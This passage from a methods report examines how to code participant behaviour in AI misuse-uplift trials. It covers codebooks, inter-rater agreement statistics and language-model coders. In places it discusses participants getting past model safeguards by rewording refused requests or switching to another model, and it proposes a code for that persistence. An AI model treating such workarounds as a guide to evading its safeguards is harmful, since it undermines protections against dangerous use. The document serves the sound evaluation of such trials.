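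Seven numeric measures accompany the codes: the number of words, sources and step-by-step lists; the density of technical terms and of connecting words such as "therefore"; the clarity of the writing; and the similarity between responses within an arm. These measures mostly describe how participants wrote and are weak evidence of how they solved the task.

The codebook's main limitation is that Zhang and colleagues applied it mostly to the reflections participants wrote after each task, even though their software logged nearly all of the participants' messages to the models. The codes therefore record what people said they did. A participant who pasted in every question but didn't mention it would be coded as having made no direct answer requests, although the log would contain many.

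Zhang and colleagues also gave the two arms different instructions for the reflections. They asked the control arm about its primary methods of finding information, and the AI arm what it had used the models for. Control participants would probably have described more independent research even if both arms had done the same amount. The researchers didn't ask either arm whether they had checked what they found, so someone who checked carefully but didn't mention it would count as not having checked.

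Duncker's warning applies to a prominent claim in the trial's abstract, that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure is the share of participants who did not receive the code for difficulty with safeguards. The prompts asked about unhelpful or frustrating moments with the models, but not specifically about refusals, so some of the 89.6% may have met several refusals and not thought them worth mentioning. Researchers could check by counting refusals in the chat logs.

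It is also unclear what unit the percentages are based on. Zhang and colleagues describe them as proportions of participants who received a code at least once, and the trial had 57 participants. But the 83.1% reported for verification cannot be a proportion of 57 or fewer people. That figure and all the others for the AI arm fit a total of 77, so the unit may have been something like one participant's work on one set of questions. Whatever the unit was, recording only whether a code appeared at least once does not distinguish checking one answer in fifty from checking them all.

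The reflections contain information that logs would miss. One participant reported that Claude and Gemini had disagreed about whether water could be used in a procedure, and that this had made outside research crucial. A chat log would include both answers, but a coder would have to guess why the participant then searched the web. Researchers could code the logs for what people did and use the reflections to help explain it.

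### One excerpt coded both ways

In an invented example, a participant has to write instructions for making 10 ml of blue food colouring diluted to one part in 100. The table adapts METR's labels to laboratory work and applies Zhang and colleagues' codes to the events rather than to a later reflection.

| Time | Event | Activity label | Yes-or-no codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:40 | Asks the AI for the steps | Writing prompt | Direct answer request or LLM research |
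| 0:40–1:00 | Waits for the reply | Waiting | None |
| 1:00–2:10 | Reads the reply, which gives 1 ml of colouring and 9 ml of water | Reading output | None |
| 2:10–2:20 | Pastes the steps into her instructions | Output taken | None |
| 2:20–3:00 | Checks the amounts with an online calculator | Searching for information | Verification, independent research |
| 3:00–3:30 | Changes the amounts to 0.1 ml and 9.9 ml | Clean-up | Major or minor error correction |
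| 3:30–4:00 | Numbers the steps and fixes the spacing | Clean-up | None |

The AI's amounts would have made the solution ten times too strong. A researcher would learn from the activity labels that the participant spent a quarter of her time cleaning up the AI's text, but not that half of the clean-up fixed a serious mistake and the other half was cosmetic. The yes-or-no codes record the check and the correction but not how long anything took.

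Two coders could follow Zhang and colleagues' rules and still disagree about whether correcting a tenfold error in concentration is major or minor. A correction is major if it fixes a flaw that "would materially change the outcome", as a tenfold error would. But minor corrections include mistakes in units and numbers, and the codebook's examples include changing 10µ to 1µ, which is also a tenfold change, and millilitres to microlitres, a thousandfold change. The coders need a rule based on consequences, such as coding a correction as major if following the uncorrected instructions would have caused the task to fail.

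The opening request is ambiguous too, because asking a model for a protocol counts as research under the codebook, but here the protocol is the answer the participant must submit. Coding any request for the finished product as a direct answer request could settle this.

Suppose the participant's reflection reads, "The AI gave me the steps straight away and I felt confident about the result." A coder who saw only this sentence would record help from the AI and confidence, but no verification or error correction, even though catching the AI's mistake was the most important thing the participant did.

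### Codes for a misuse trial

METR wanted to know where developers' time went, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to describe how novices worked with AI. A trial of misuse risk also needs codes for whether participants worked as an attacker might, whether they used shortcuts that only the trial allowed, and whether they acted on the AI's advice. Neither codebook has these codes, although a few existing ones come close. The table suggests some starting points.

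| Code | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Persists after an obstacle | Rewords a refused request or tries another source | Sends the same request again unchanged |
| Uses a trial-specific shortcut | Copies from an answer key or works backwards from the answer options | Uses a published protocol that anyone could find |
| Acts on advice | Requests the material or carries out the step that a source recommended | Copies the advice into her notes and does something else |

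The last code is the hardest to apply, because the advice and the action are often in different records. A participant might ask about a reagent on Monday, request it on Wednesday and use it the following week. For each piece of advice, the coder would have to search the request log and laboratory notebook for a matching action within a fixed period. METR's label for AI output that developers took is the nearest equivalent, but it works because the suggestion and the developer's finished code appear on the same screen.

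Experts should separately code whether the advice was correct. Together, the two codes would help determine whether manual skill or wrong advice held back the AI arm in Active Site's trial. Participants might also have received correct advice and ignored it, which would suggest they needed more training in using AI or more reason to trust it.

A participant may act as the AI advised because she found the same recommendation on a website, so coders should record every source she consulted before acting. Defining the code in terms of advice from any source, as the table does, also lets coders apply it to a control participant following a YouTube video. Researchers could then compare how often participants in each arm received good advice and how often they followed it.

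## How closely must coders agree?

Even with a good codebook, two people who watch the same recording will sometimes code it differently. One may think a participant checked the AI's advice, while the other thinks she only glanced at a web page. Researchers measure this by having at least two people independently code some of the same segments. If coders often disagree, a difference between the arms could partly reflect who did the coding. Close agreement is reassuring but doesn't make the codes correct, because coders can share a misunderstanding.

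### One example, several measures

In an invented example, two coders each watch 200 segments of screen recordings and decide whether each segment shows a trial-specific shortcut.

| | Coder B: shortcut | Coder B: no shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: shortcut | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Coder A: no shortcut | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of segments that both coders coded the same way:

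percent agreement = (4 + 184) ÷ 200 = 94%

This figure is easy to understand, but it is almost certain to be high when a code is rare. Someone who answered "no" for all 200 segments without watching the recordings would agree with either coder on 95% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that coders would reach by chance. It assumes that each coder hands out codes at random but keeps to their own overall rate, which here is 5% "yes" for both:

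chance agreement = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The standard version suits two coders who put every segment into one of a fixed set of categories.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead. The coders disagreed on 12 of the 200 segments, or 6%. Between them they gave 400 codes, of which 20 were "yes", and two codes drawn at random from those 400 would differ 9.5% of the time:

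alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement = 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.095 = 0.37

Alpha and kappa are nearly equal here because the two coders said "yes" equally often. When coders use a code at different rates, kappa tends to be slightly higher, because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate, while alpha uses their combined rate.

Alpha is also more flexible, because it allows missing codes, numerical scales and any number of coders. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders score 12 items from 1 to 5, with seven scores missing. Alpha is 0.74 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.85 if small mismatches count less than large ones. The second version would suit a code for how serious an error in the AI's advice was.

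Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that coders guess only when they are unsure, and takes a lopsided result, with almost every segment in one category, as a sign that they seldom guessed. For a yes-or-no code, the resulting coefficient, AC1, uses the average share of "yes" codes:

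chance agreement = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.93

None of these figures directly shows how often one coder confirms a shortcut that the other has seen. Agreement on positive cases does:

positive agreement = (2 × 4) ÷ (10 + 10) = 40%

| Measure | Result | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 94% | Always worth reporting, but not alone |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | Two coders and a code that is neither very rare nor nearly universal |
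| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | More than two coders, missing codes or a numerical scale |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | A lopsided code, when agreement on the typical segment is what matters |
| Positive agreement | 40% | A rare code that is itself the finding |

### Which figure matters when the code is rare

Kappa and AC1 are calculated from the same 94% observed agreement, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5% of segments under kappa and 9.5% under AC1. Statisticians have argued for decades over how best to estimate chance agreement.

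Gwet illustrates the case against kappa with an example in which two raters judge whether 125 people have a trait. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree on the other seven, so they agree on 94.4%. Yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, indicating agreement worse than chance. Gwet calls this a paradox, and AC1 for the same data would be 0.94. But the raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait, so the negative figure would be the more useful warning if a study's conclusions depended on the people without it.

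An experiment in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives AC1 stronger support. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much of the agreement came from guessing. When 99% of the right answers fell in one category, true reliability averaged 0.56. AC1 was close, at 0.62, while kappa was 0.04. Across all conditions, plain percent agreement predicted true reliability best, although it was 13 percentage points too high on average.

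However, "true reliability" in this experiment is an average over all items, nearly all of which belonged to the common category. Suppose two coders are each wrong about a fifth of segments, and only 1 segment in 100 really shows a shortcut. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of segments, close to the 69% in the experiment's most lopsided condition. But in every 100 segments, each coder will flag on average about 20 that show no shortcut and less than one that does. AC1 would be about 0.52 and kappa about 0.02, so kappa gives the better idea of how far to trust a flag.

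The choice of statistic therefore depends on the claim. AC1 and percent agreement support a claim that shortcuts were rare reasonably well. To claim that shortcuts inflated the AI arm's score, or that particular participants took them, researchers need coders who can recognise a shortcut, so positive agreement matters most. Relying on AC1 for these claims is dangerous because the imaginary coder who always answers "no" would get an AC1 of 0.95 with either real coder, higher than the 0.93 the real coders achieved with each other, despite a kappa of zero and a positive agreement of 0%.

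Some positive agreement can arise by chance. If two coders each said "yes" at random to 5% of segments, each would confirm about 5% of the other's flags. Removing that chance agreement from a positive agreement of 40% gives (40 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 37%. This corrected figure is exactly kappa, as it is whenever both coders say "yes" equally often.

Each coder alone would have reported shortcuts in 5% of segments. The figure is 2% if only segments where both coders saw a shortcut are counted, and 8% if segments where either saw one are counted. A researcher would need to narrow that range before judging whether shortcuts explain a small gap between the arms.

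### Agreeing on when an activity starts

Coders of screen recordings often have to decide where a segment begins and ends, and what to call it. One coder might mark a wait for the AI's reply from 2:00 to 3:00, and another from 2:10 to 3:10. They agree about the activity and its length, but not about when it started.

Researchers could treat each second as a separate segment. The coders would then agree on 580 of the 600 seconds (97%), and alpha would be 0.81. Positive agreement would be 83%, since they overlap for 50 of the 60 seconds that each marked. These figures describe the overlap fairly well, but a confidence interval calculated from 600 observations would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because each coder made only two decisions about timing.

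Statisticians call the task of finding the segments "unitizing". *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (Krippendorff, 2004) presents a version of alpha for coders who must identify units within continuous text or similar material. In general, this approach compares the lengths over which coders' segments match and differ with the lengths expected by chance. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for a family of such measures.

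A simpler method counts two segments as a match if they have the same code and their start times differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. The segments in the example match with a tolerance of ten seconds but not with five. Researchers should therefore choose the tolerance before comparing the codes, and base it on how long the activity usually lasts. A ten-second difference hardly matters in half an hour of debugging, but some waits for an AI's response are shorter than ten seconds.

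The right measure also depends on what the researchers will do with the codes. If one coder marks a single minute of waiting and another marks three shorter waits with two-second gaps between them, their total waiting times are almost the same. That is good enough for a chart of how people spent their time, but the difference between one wait and three would be a serious disagreement in a study of how often people paused.

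### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Many researchers interpret a coefficient by comparing it with a set of cut-offs. The best-known scale comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. It labels agreement "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. On this scale, the kappa of 0.37 in the example is "fair". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch offered these bands as a useful guide but acknowledged that they were arbitrary.

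The other common cut-offs come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, which recommends relying on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from codes between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits are stricter and concern what researchers may conclude, but they are also conventions, because coders' errors don't change suddenly at 0.80.

The label given to a level of agreement can also depend on which coefficient the researchers chose. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's scale, their agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1.

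Kappa also depends on how common a code is, even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two coders each detect 80% of the segments that should receive a code (their sensitivity) and correctly leave out 95% of those that shouldn't (their specificity). If their errors are independent and 30% of segments should receive the code, kappa will be about 0.59. If only 3% should, kappa will be about 0.24. With a fixed cut-off of 0.40, these coders would pass on the common code and fail on the rare one, although they apply both equally accurately.

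A better approach is to work out how much error the conclusion can tolerate. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this for timings taken from video. Three experts made 300 time measurements, and the researchers averaged their results to create a reference set. They then simulated 4,900 evaluators with different combinations of random and systematic error, which let them relate the level of agreement to the amount of error. METR could have used the same approach to find out how much labelling error it would take to change its estimates of time spent waiting for AI.

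### What coding errors do to a comparison

If coders make the same errors in both arms, they will usually shrink the difference between the arms. The share of segments they code as "yes" is

coded share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose participants check the AI's or a website's advice in 40% of segments in one arm and 20% in the other, and that coders have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The coded shares are

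0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 35%

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20%

The true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 15. The second arm's figure is correct only because the coders' false alarms happen to equal the number of checks they missed. As with errors in the records of AI use, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.75. A trial would need almost 80% more participants to detect the smaller gap as reliably as the true one.

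The same errors distort a comparison between arms more when a code is rare. If shortcuts appear in 4% of the first arm's segments and 2% of the second's, the coded shares are 8% and 6.5%. The first arm has twice as many shortcuts as the second but appears to have less than a quarter more. Most of the segments that coders flag in each arm are false alarms.

Errors that differ between the arms are more dangerous, because they can create an apparent difference where none exists. Chat logs are fuller than the control arm's browser histories, so coders may notice more of the AI arm's checks and also mistake more of its ordinary questions for checks.

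| Arm | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Coded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 26% |
| Control arm | 20% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 16% |

A researcher would conclude that people with AI were more careful, although both arms checked equally often. A high agreement coefficient would not rule out this error, because two coders who read the same sparse browser history will tend to miss the same checks and agree that none took place.

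Comparing agreement between the arms can catch some of these problems. In *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, a study of speech errors, listeners judged whether recordings contained an error, and the researchers calculated AC1 separately for different experimental conditions. They then resampled the recordings 5,000 times to test whether the difference in AC1 was larger than chance would explain. An uplift trial could do the same with its two arms. To catch errors that coders share, researchers would also need to compare the codes with a better record for some participants, such as screen video or an interview straight after the session.

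With good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, researchers can reverse the calculation:

true share = (coded share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the common code, this turns 35% back into 40%. For a rare code, a small error in the estimated specificity can ruin the correction, so reducing false alarms is safer than correcting for them afterwards. If the researchers think specificity is 0.93 when it is really 0.95, they will correct a coded share of 8% to 1.4% instead of the true 4%.

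### What researchers have checked so far

METR's instructions to its labellers say that it planned to compare one in ten submissions with its own hand-checked labels, and offered a $250 bonus to labellers whose timings were close enough. This check could reveal mistakes that two ordinary labellers would both make, which comparing their labels with each other would miss. But the instructions don't define "close enough", and they tie the bonus to the accuracy of the timings rather than to the choice of label. Becker and colleagues don't report the results of these checks or an agreement coefficient in their description of the labelling.

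Small timing errors could matter for METR's results. Labellers were allowed to be a few seconds out at the start and end of each activity. Suppose a developer waits for the AI 20 times during a task, for 15 seconds each time, and a labeller marks the end of each wait three seconds late. The labeller would record six minutes of waiting instead of five, a 20% error, without breaking the rule. If the labeller were early as often as late, most of the error would cancel out. Averaging the timing errors, with early marks counted as negative and late marks as positive, would show whether this was happening.

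A check on one recording in ten is also too small for rare events. Becker and colleagues found that developers had used AI when it was forbidden in 3 of 54 labelled recordings. If METR had picked five of these at random for a second look, there would have been about a three-in-four chance that none contained a violation. In that case, METR would have learned nothing about how well its labellers recognised violations.

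*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), a study of students' conversations with AI tutors, reports agreement between two people who reviewed 282 chats. A language model had scored how students took up the tutor's help in each chat, and the reviewers marked whether they agreed with the scores overall. The researchers measured agreement with the AC1 coefficient because other coefficients can be misleadingly low when most labels are the same. They reported it separately for each dataset and each level of the model's scores. A single overall figure would have hidden the reviewers' strong disagreement about chats with a score of 2, where the scoring rules were ambiguous.

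However, the reviewers judged scores they could already see. People who see a plausible score may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one, and two reviewers who both do this will appear to agree. In an uplift trial, coders should work from the original record without seeing anyone else's codes.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends calculating inter-rater reliability when people grade a trial's outcomes and setting a minimum in advance, such as an intraclass correlation (a coefficient for numerical ratings) above 0.70. It also recommends calibration sessions, in which raters practise on the same material, and checks for drift (gradual changes in how they apply the rules). These steps would be equally useful for coding process records. To detect drift, researchers could slip a few early segments into each week's work and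 check whether coders still give them the same codes.

### What a trial should report

Readers need to know what share of the segments two people coded independently, and how the researchers picked those segments. Researchers would naturally start with a random sample from both arms. For a rare code, they should add segments that a first coder has flagged, mix them with unflagged ones so that the second coder can't tell which is which, and adjust the results for the oversampling.

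Each code needs its own coefficient, because an average over 20 codes can hide poor agreement on one of them. For example, *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* tests a checklist for describing recovery stories, and reports percent agreement and a coefficient with its interval for most items. For an item about difficulty seeing, raters who coded the same stories twice gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, but the average kappa was zero. Readers who see both figures can tell that the item hardly ever applied, and that the study therefore provides little evidence of how well raters recognise it.

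In the example of 200 segments, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.09 to 0.65, so the coding could be anywhere from almost useless to fairly good. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats the segments as independent, and segments from the same participant usually resemble each other. Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole participants, rather than single segments, and recalculates the coefficient each time. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) describes free software that calculates bootstrap intervals for alpha.

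Researchers should calculate agreement from the coders' original codes, before any discussion, and report how they settled disagreements. Discussion can fix careless mistakes, but a junior coder may defer to a senior one. A third coder who doesn't know the participant's arm or the first two codes is a better judge of close calls.

If the 200 segments came from a trial with 2,000, a short report on the shortcut code could read: "Two coders independently coded a random 10% of segments. They agreed on 94% of them. Both coders marked a shortcut in 4 segments, only one did in 12, and neither did in 184. Kappa was 0.37 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.65) and positive agreement was 40% (18% to 66%). A third coder, who did not know which trial arm the segments came from, settled the 12 disagreements."

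Settling those 12 disputes would correct only the sample. At the same rate, a second coder would have disagreed with the first on about 108 of the other 1,800 segments, which only one person coded. Rechecking the 90 or so shortcuts flagged in those segments would take little time and remove many false alarms, but it wouldn't find the shortcuts the first coder missed. If the trial's conclusion depends on this code, two people should code every segment.

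## Can a language model do the coding?

Having two people code every segment is slow. Participants in Active Site's AI arm averaged 23 prompts per person per day, so 77 people attending all 39 sessions would have sent about 69,000. At 30 seconds a prompt, one coder would need about 575 hours to read them once, not counting the replies. A language model could finish in a day or less, so researchers increasingly use an AI coder, a model that reads each segment and assigns codes from the codebook.

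### Setting up an AI coder

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five models and three people code 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI tool. Every model received the same prompt, which contained all 72 codes with their definitions and a fixed answer format. The researchers sent one message at a time so the codes for one message couldn't influence the next.

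However, a message can be impossible to code without its context. "Yes, do that" might be a participant accepting dangerous advice or agreeing to change a font. Researchers can include the preceding messages in the prompt and ask the model to code only the last one. For codes that depend on what the participant did next, they would also need to include later log entries.

They should also fix the model version and the prompt before coding the full set, because a company may update or withdraw a model halfway through. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction*, a 2026 study of chat logs, froze its procedure once the codebook and prompts were stable, and recorded the provider, the versions and the rules for retrying failed requests. A second run on the same segments shows how repeatable the codes are. When Liu and colleagues reran four of their models, kappa between the two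 runs was 0.87 or higher. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so people still need to code a sample for comparison, without seeing the AI's codes.

The final check should use a separate sample from the one used to improve the prompt. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the one model it tested agreed more closely with a human consensus after people refined the prompts. But the researchers chose the prompts and measured agreement on the same five transcripts, so agreement may be lower on new ones.

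In biology trials, a model with safeguards may refuse to read a transcript about growing viruses, so the missing codes would be concentrated in the most sensitive conversations. Researchers should count these refusals separately instead of recording them as "no".

### What the AI coder found in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial

The AI coder in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial read mainly the reflections that participants wrote after each task. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93.5% of the AI arm described using models for research, 83.1% checking a model's output, and 80.5% asking for a direct answer. About half (51.9%) were unsure which model to believe. Most (89.6%) reported no difficulty with safeguards, from which Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use.

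A reflection that doesn't mention difficulty is weak evidence that the participant had none. In the same trial, Zhang and colleagues also gave the long virology task to four models working alone, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such a refusal could have switched to another model within seconds and forgotten about it by the end of the task. The omission would still suggest that the safeguards were easy to get around, but not that participants seldom ran into them.

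The accuracy of the coding is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues don't name the model they used or report any comparison with human coders. They cite an earlier study that found AI-assisted analysis sound, but that study used a different codebook and concerned social networks.

People could probably have coded this material by hand. The published numbers of tasks and participants imply roughly 450 to 900 task attempts, depending on whether the participant numbers are per arm or in total. If each attempt produced one reflection that took five minutes to code, one person would have needed 40 to 75 hours. Coding a random 100 reflections by hand would have taken about a day and shown how far to trust the model's coding of the rest.

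### Refusals in an arm without AI

One of the codes is called "LLM refusal". The AI coder gave it to 24.7% of the AI arm and 22.1% of the control arm, although the control arm had no AI that could refuse anything. The printed codebook doesn't define the code, so there are several possible explanations:

- The code may record refusals by the AI coder itself, when it declined to process a text about dangerous pathogens. This would fit the similar rates in the two arms.
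- The AI coder may have mistaken imagined events for real ones. The researchers asked control participants which obstacles an LLM might have helped them overcome, so their reflections often discuss AI they didn't have. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) lists confusion between hypothetical and experienced events among the known errors of AI coders.
- Some control participants may have been describing earlier tasks. Ten people in the trial alternated between working with and without AI.
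- The code may mean something else, such as a participant choosing not to use an LLM.

The published material doesn't settle which is right, but the answer matters for the claim about safeguards. If the code correctly identifies refusals in the AI arm, 24.7% of that arm reported one, more than twice the 10.4% the coder marked as having difficulty with safeguards. If the control arm's 22.1% are false alarms, most of the refusals coded in the AI arm could be too.

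Future trials could use the control arm to test AI coders. If the coder assigns a code such as "verification of LLM output" to someone who wasn't given an LLM, then almost always either the coder has made a mistake or the participant has broken the rules. Zhang and colleagues list their seven codes for interaction with AI as not applicable to the control arm, so readers can't run this test.

False alarms matter most for rare codes. Suppose the AI coder had wrongly assigned both the verification code and the safeguards code to 5% of the control arm. If it made false alarms at the same rate in the AI arm and missed no real cases, the corrected shares would be

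verification = (83.1% − 5%) ÷ (100% − 5%) = 82.2%

difficulty with safeguards = (10.4% − 5%) ÷ (100% − 5%) = 5.7%

The first figure hardly changes, while the second falls by almost half. The actual false alarm rate may well be higher in the AI arm, because reflections there mention AI more often and the coder has more chances to go wrong. Researchers also can't use the control arm to measure how many real cases the coder misses. They could test that by writing some reflections with known codes and mixing them in with the real ones.

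### Two sets of results that don't fit together

Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of participants who received each code at least once, and used statistical models to estimate how much more often each code appeared in the AI arm's responses than in the control arm's. The table compares some of the results.

| Code | Modelled difference per response | AI arm, ever coded | Control arm, ever coded |
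|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | +45 points | 10.4% | 2.9% |
| Protocol lookup | +40 points | 13.0% | 35.3% |
| Lossy summary (leaves out or distorts details) | +40 points | 2.6% | Not applicable |
| Overwhelm | +40 points | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| Major error correction | +37 points | 16.9% | 10.3% |

If only 10.4% of participants ever expressed gratitude, the average share of a participant's responses expressing it cannot exceed 10.4%. A difference of 45 percentage points is far above that limit, and the low end of its 95% interval is 4 points. The two analyses give results in opposite directions for protocol lookup and overwhelm. One analysis models a difference between the arms for lossy summary, but the other treats that code as not applicable to the control arm.

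Zhang and colleagues warn that the participant figures are not meant for comparing the arms. This is a fair reply to the changes of direction, but it doesn't address the ceiling on gratitude, which comes from the AI arm alone.

The weighting may explain some of the mismatch. The models weight questions equally within each task set and task sets equally overall, so a few grateful people could have a large effect on the results if they answered questions that hardly anyone else did.

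The two analyses may also use different data. For the models, the researchers kept only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, and only task sets with at least eight such questions. If "question" means "task", this rule would exclude all eight task sets, because six had only one or two participants per task and the other two had only one and three tasks. Either "question" means something else here or the description contains a mistake.

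The statistical method is another possible cause. For very rare codes, the researchers sometimes used a fallback method that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. In a model like theirs, this can pull a rate near zero towards 50%, by an amount that depends on how much data each arm has. Alternatively, one of the tables may contain an error. Publishing the number of responses with each code in each arm would help settle this.

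The paper draws two conclusions from the modelled figures. Based partly on the 37-point difference, it suggests that the benefit of AI may come more from correcting major errors than from explanations or information gathering. But participants chose error detection as the AI's most useful help only 12% of the time, compared with 35% for explaining concepts. The paper also tentatively concludes from a 39-point rise in frustration that AI doesn't necessarily make tasks feel easier, although the AI arm rated its tasks as less difficult than the control arm did. Both conclusions are best treated as guesses until someone checks the coding.

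### When the AI wrote the participant's notes

An AI coder can also give participants credit for a chatbot's reasoning. Suppose a participant's notes on making yoghurt include "A longer fermentation makes it more sour because the bacteria turn more of the milk sugar into acid." A coder would reasonably mark this as an explanation of a mechanism, and perhaps as the participant's own reasoning. But if the participant pasted it from a chatbot, it shows only that she had access to a good explanation.

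Zhang and colleagues conclude from the length and style of the AI arm's responses that many contained text written by a model. The AI coder found explanations of mechanisms 21 percentage points more often in the AI arm, but models may have written some of those explanations. Expressions of confidence could also come from the models, since chatbots often write in a confident tone.

Both language models and human coders can mistake chatbot text copied into a participant's notes for the participant's own reasoning. To reduce this error, researchers can compare the notes with the logged replies and mark any long matching passages before coding begins, though this won't catch text that the participant reworded. They can also measure how often the error occurs by giving the coder some unedited chatbot replies labelled as participants' notes. If the coder marks half of them as independent reasoning,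 researchers can't use that code to measure how much participants in the AI arm reasoned for themselves.

### How well AI coders agree with people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models with human coders on one yes-or-no code from each of 14 political science studies. They coded 100 texts per study themselves and had the models do the same. In the seven studies where people agreed most, agreement between people averaged 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), and agreement between people and models was 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except the oldest. In the other seven, agreement was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

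The models also tended to disagree with people, and with one another, on the texts that people disagreed about. This suggests that many disagreements come from unclear texts or unclear rules. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook, and agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but two older ones got worse. A practical approach is therefore to run several models and have people review the segments on which the models differ. But the three people had no training or practice round, so the results don't show that AI matches a well-trained team.

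Liu and colleagues set a harder task, because a message could receive several of the 72 codes. They measured overlap by dividing the number of codes both coders gave by the number either gave. The average overlap was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models did worse by the usual standard. But an education expert who didn't know who had produced each set of codes preferred the human set 51.5% of the time and the AI set 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

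The human coders had held three rounds of discussion before coding, which may have given them shared habits that the models didn't have. Some of those habits were probably good, and others may have been mistakes. A single expert can't settle which were which, but the result is a reason to have someone judge disputed codes blind instead of assuming that the human code is right.

Zhang and colleagues' codebook, with 21 codes that can overlap, falls between these two cases. Evidence from other projects can't replace a check on the trial's own data, since published agreement between AI and human coders ranges from a kappa of 0.46 to 1.0, according to *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*

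### When the prompt changes the conclusion

A model can agree well with human coders on single segments and still produce a wrong comparison between groups. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 text-coding tasks with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They ran each test once with human codes and again with each set of AI codes. They counted an error whenever the AI codes changed whether a difference was statistically significant or reversed the direction of a significant one.

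Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or by accident, because of choices such as which model and prompt to use. Even with the best models, the conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time. In 94.4% of cases where the human codes showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68.3% of cases where the human codes did show a significant difference, at least one combination reversed it. A researcher who tried a few prompts and kept the most interesting result could therefore report a difference that the human codes don't show, or the opposite of one they do.

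The 31% is probably too high for current models, because more capable models made fewer errors and the strongest in the study was GPT-4o. The measure is also strict, since changing a few codes can easily make a barely significant result non-significant. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, and many comparisons of process codes in uplift trials will be near it too because the trials are small. High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

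Researchers can reduce the risk of a misleading result by choosing the model and prompt before they see any comparison between the arms, then repeating the analysis with a few other models and prompts and reporting every result. If participants in the AI arm appear to check more advice than those in the other arm under one prompt, but less under another, the trial has not established a difference in checking.

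### Coding screen recordings

AI coding is more attractive for video because people code video so slowly. Peng and Feng (2026), in *Single-agent vs. Multi-agents for Automated Video Analysis of On-Screen Collaborative Learning Behaviors*, tested three models on screen recordings of students who used chatbots, web searches and a shared document. They cut the recordings into 20-second clips, gave the models one frame per second, and compared the models' codes with human codes for 507 clips.

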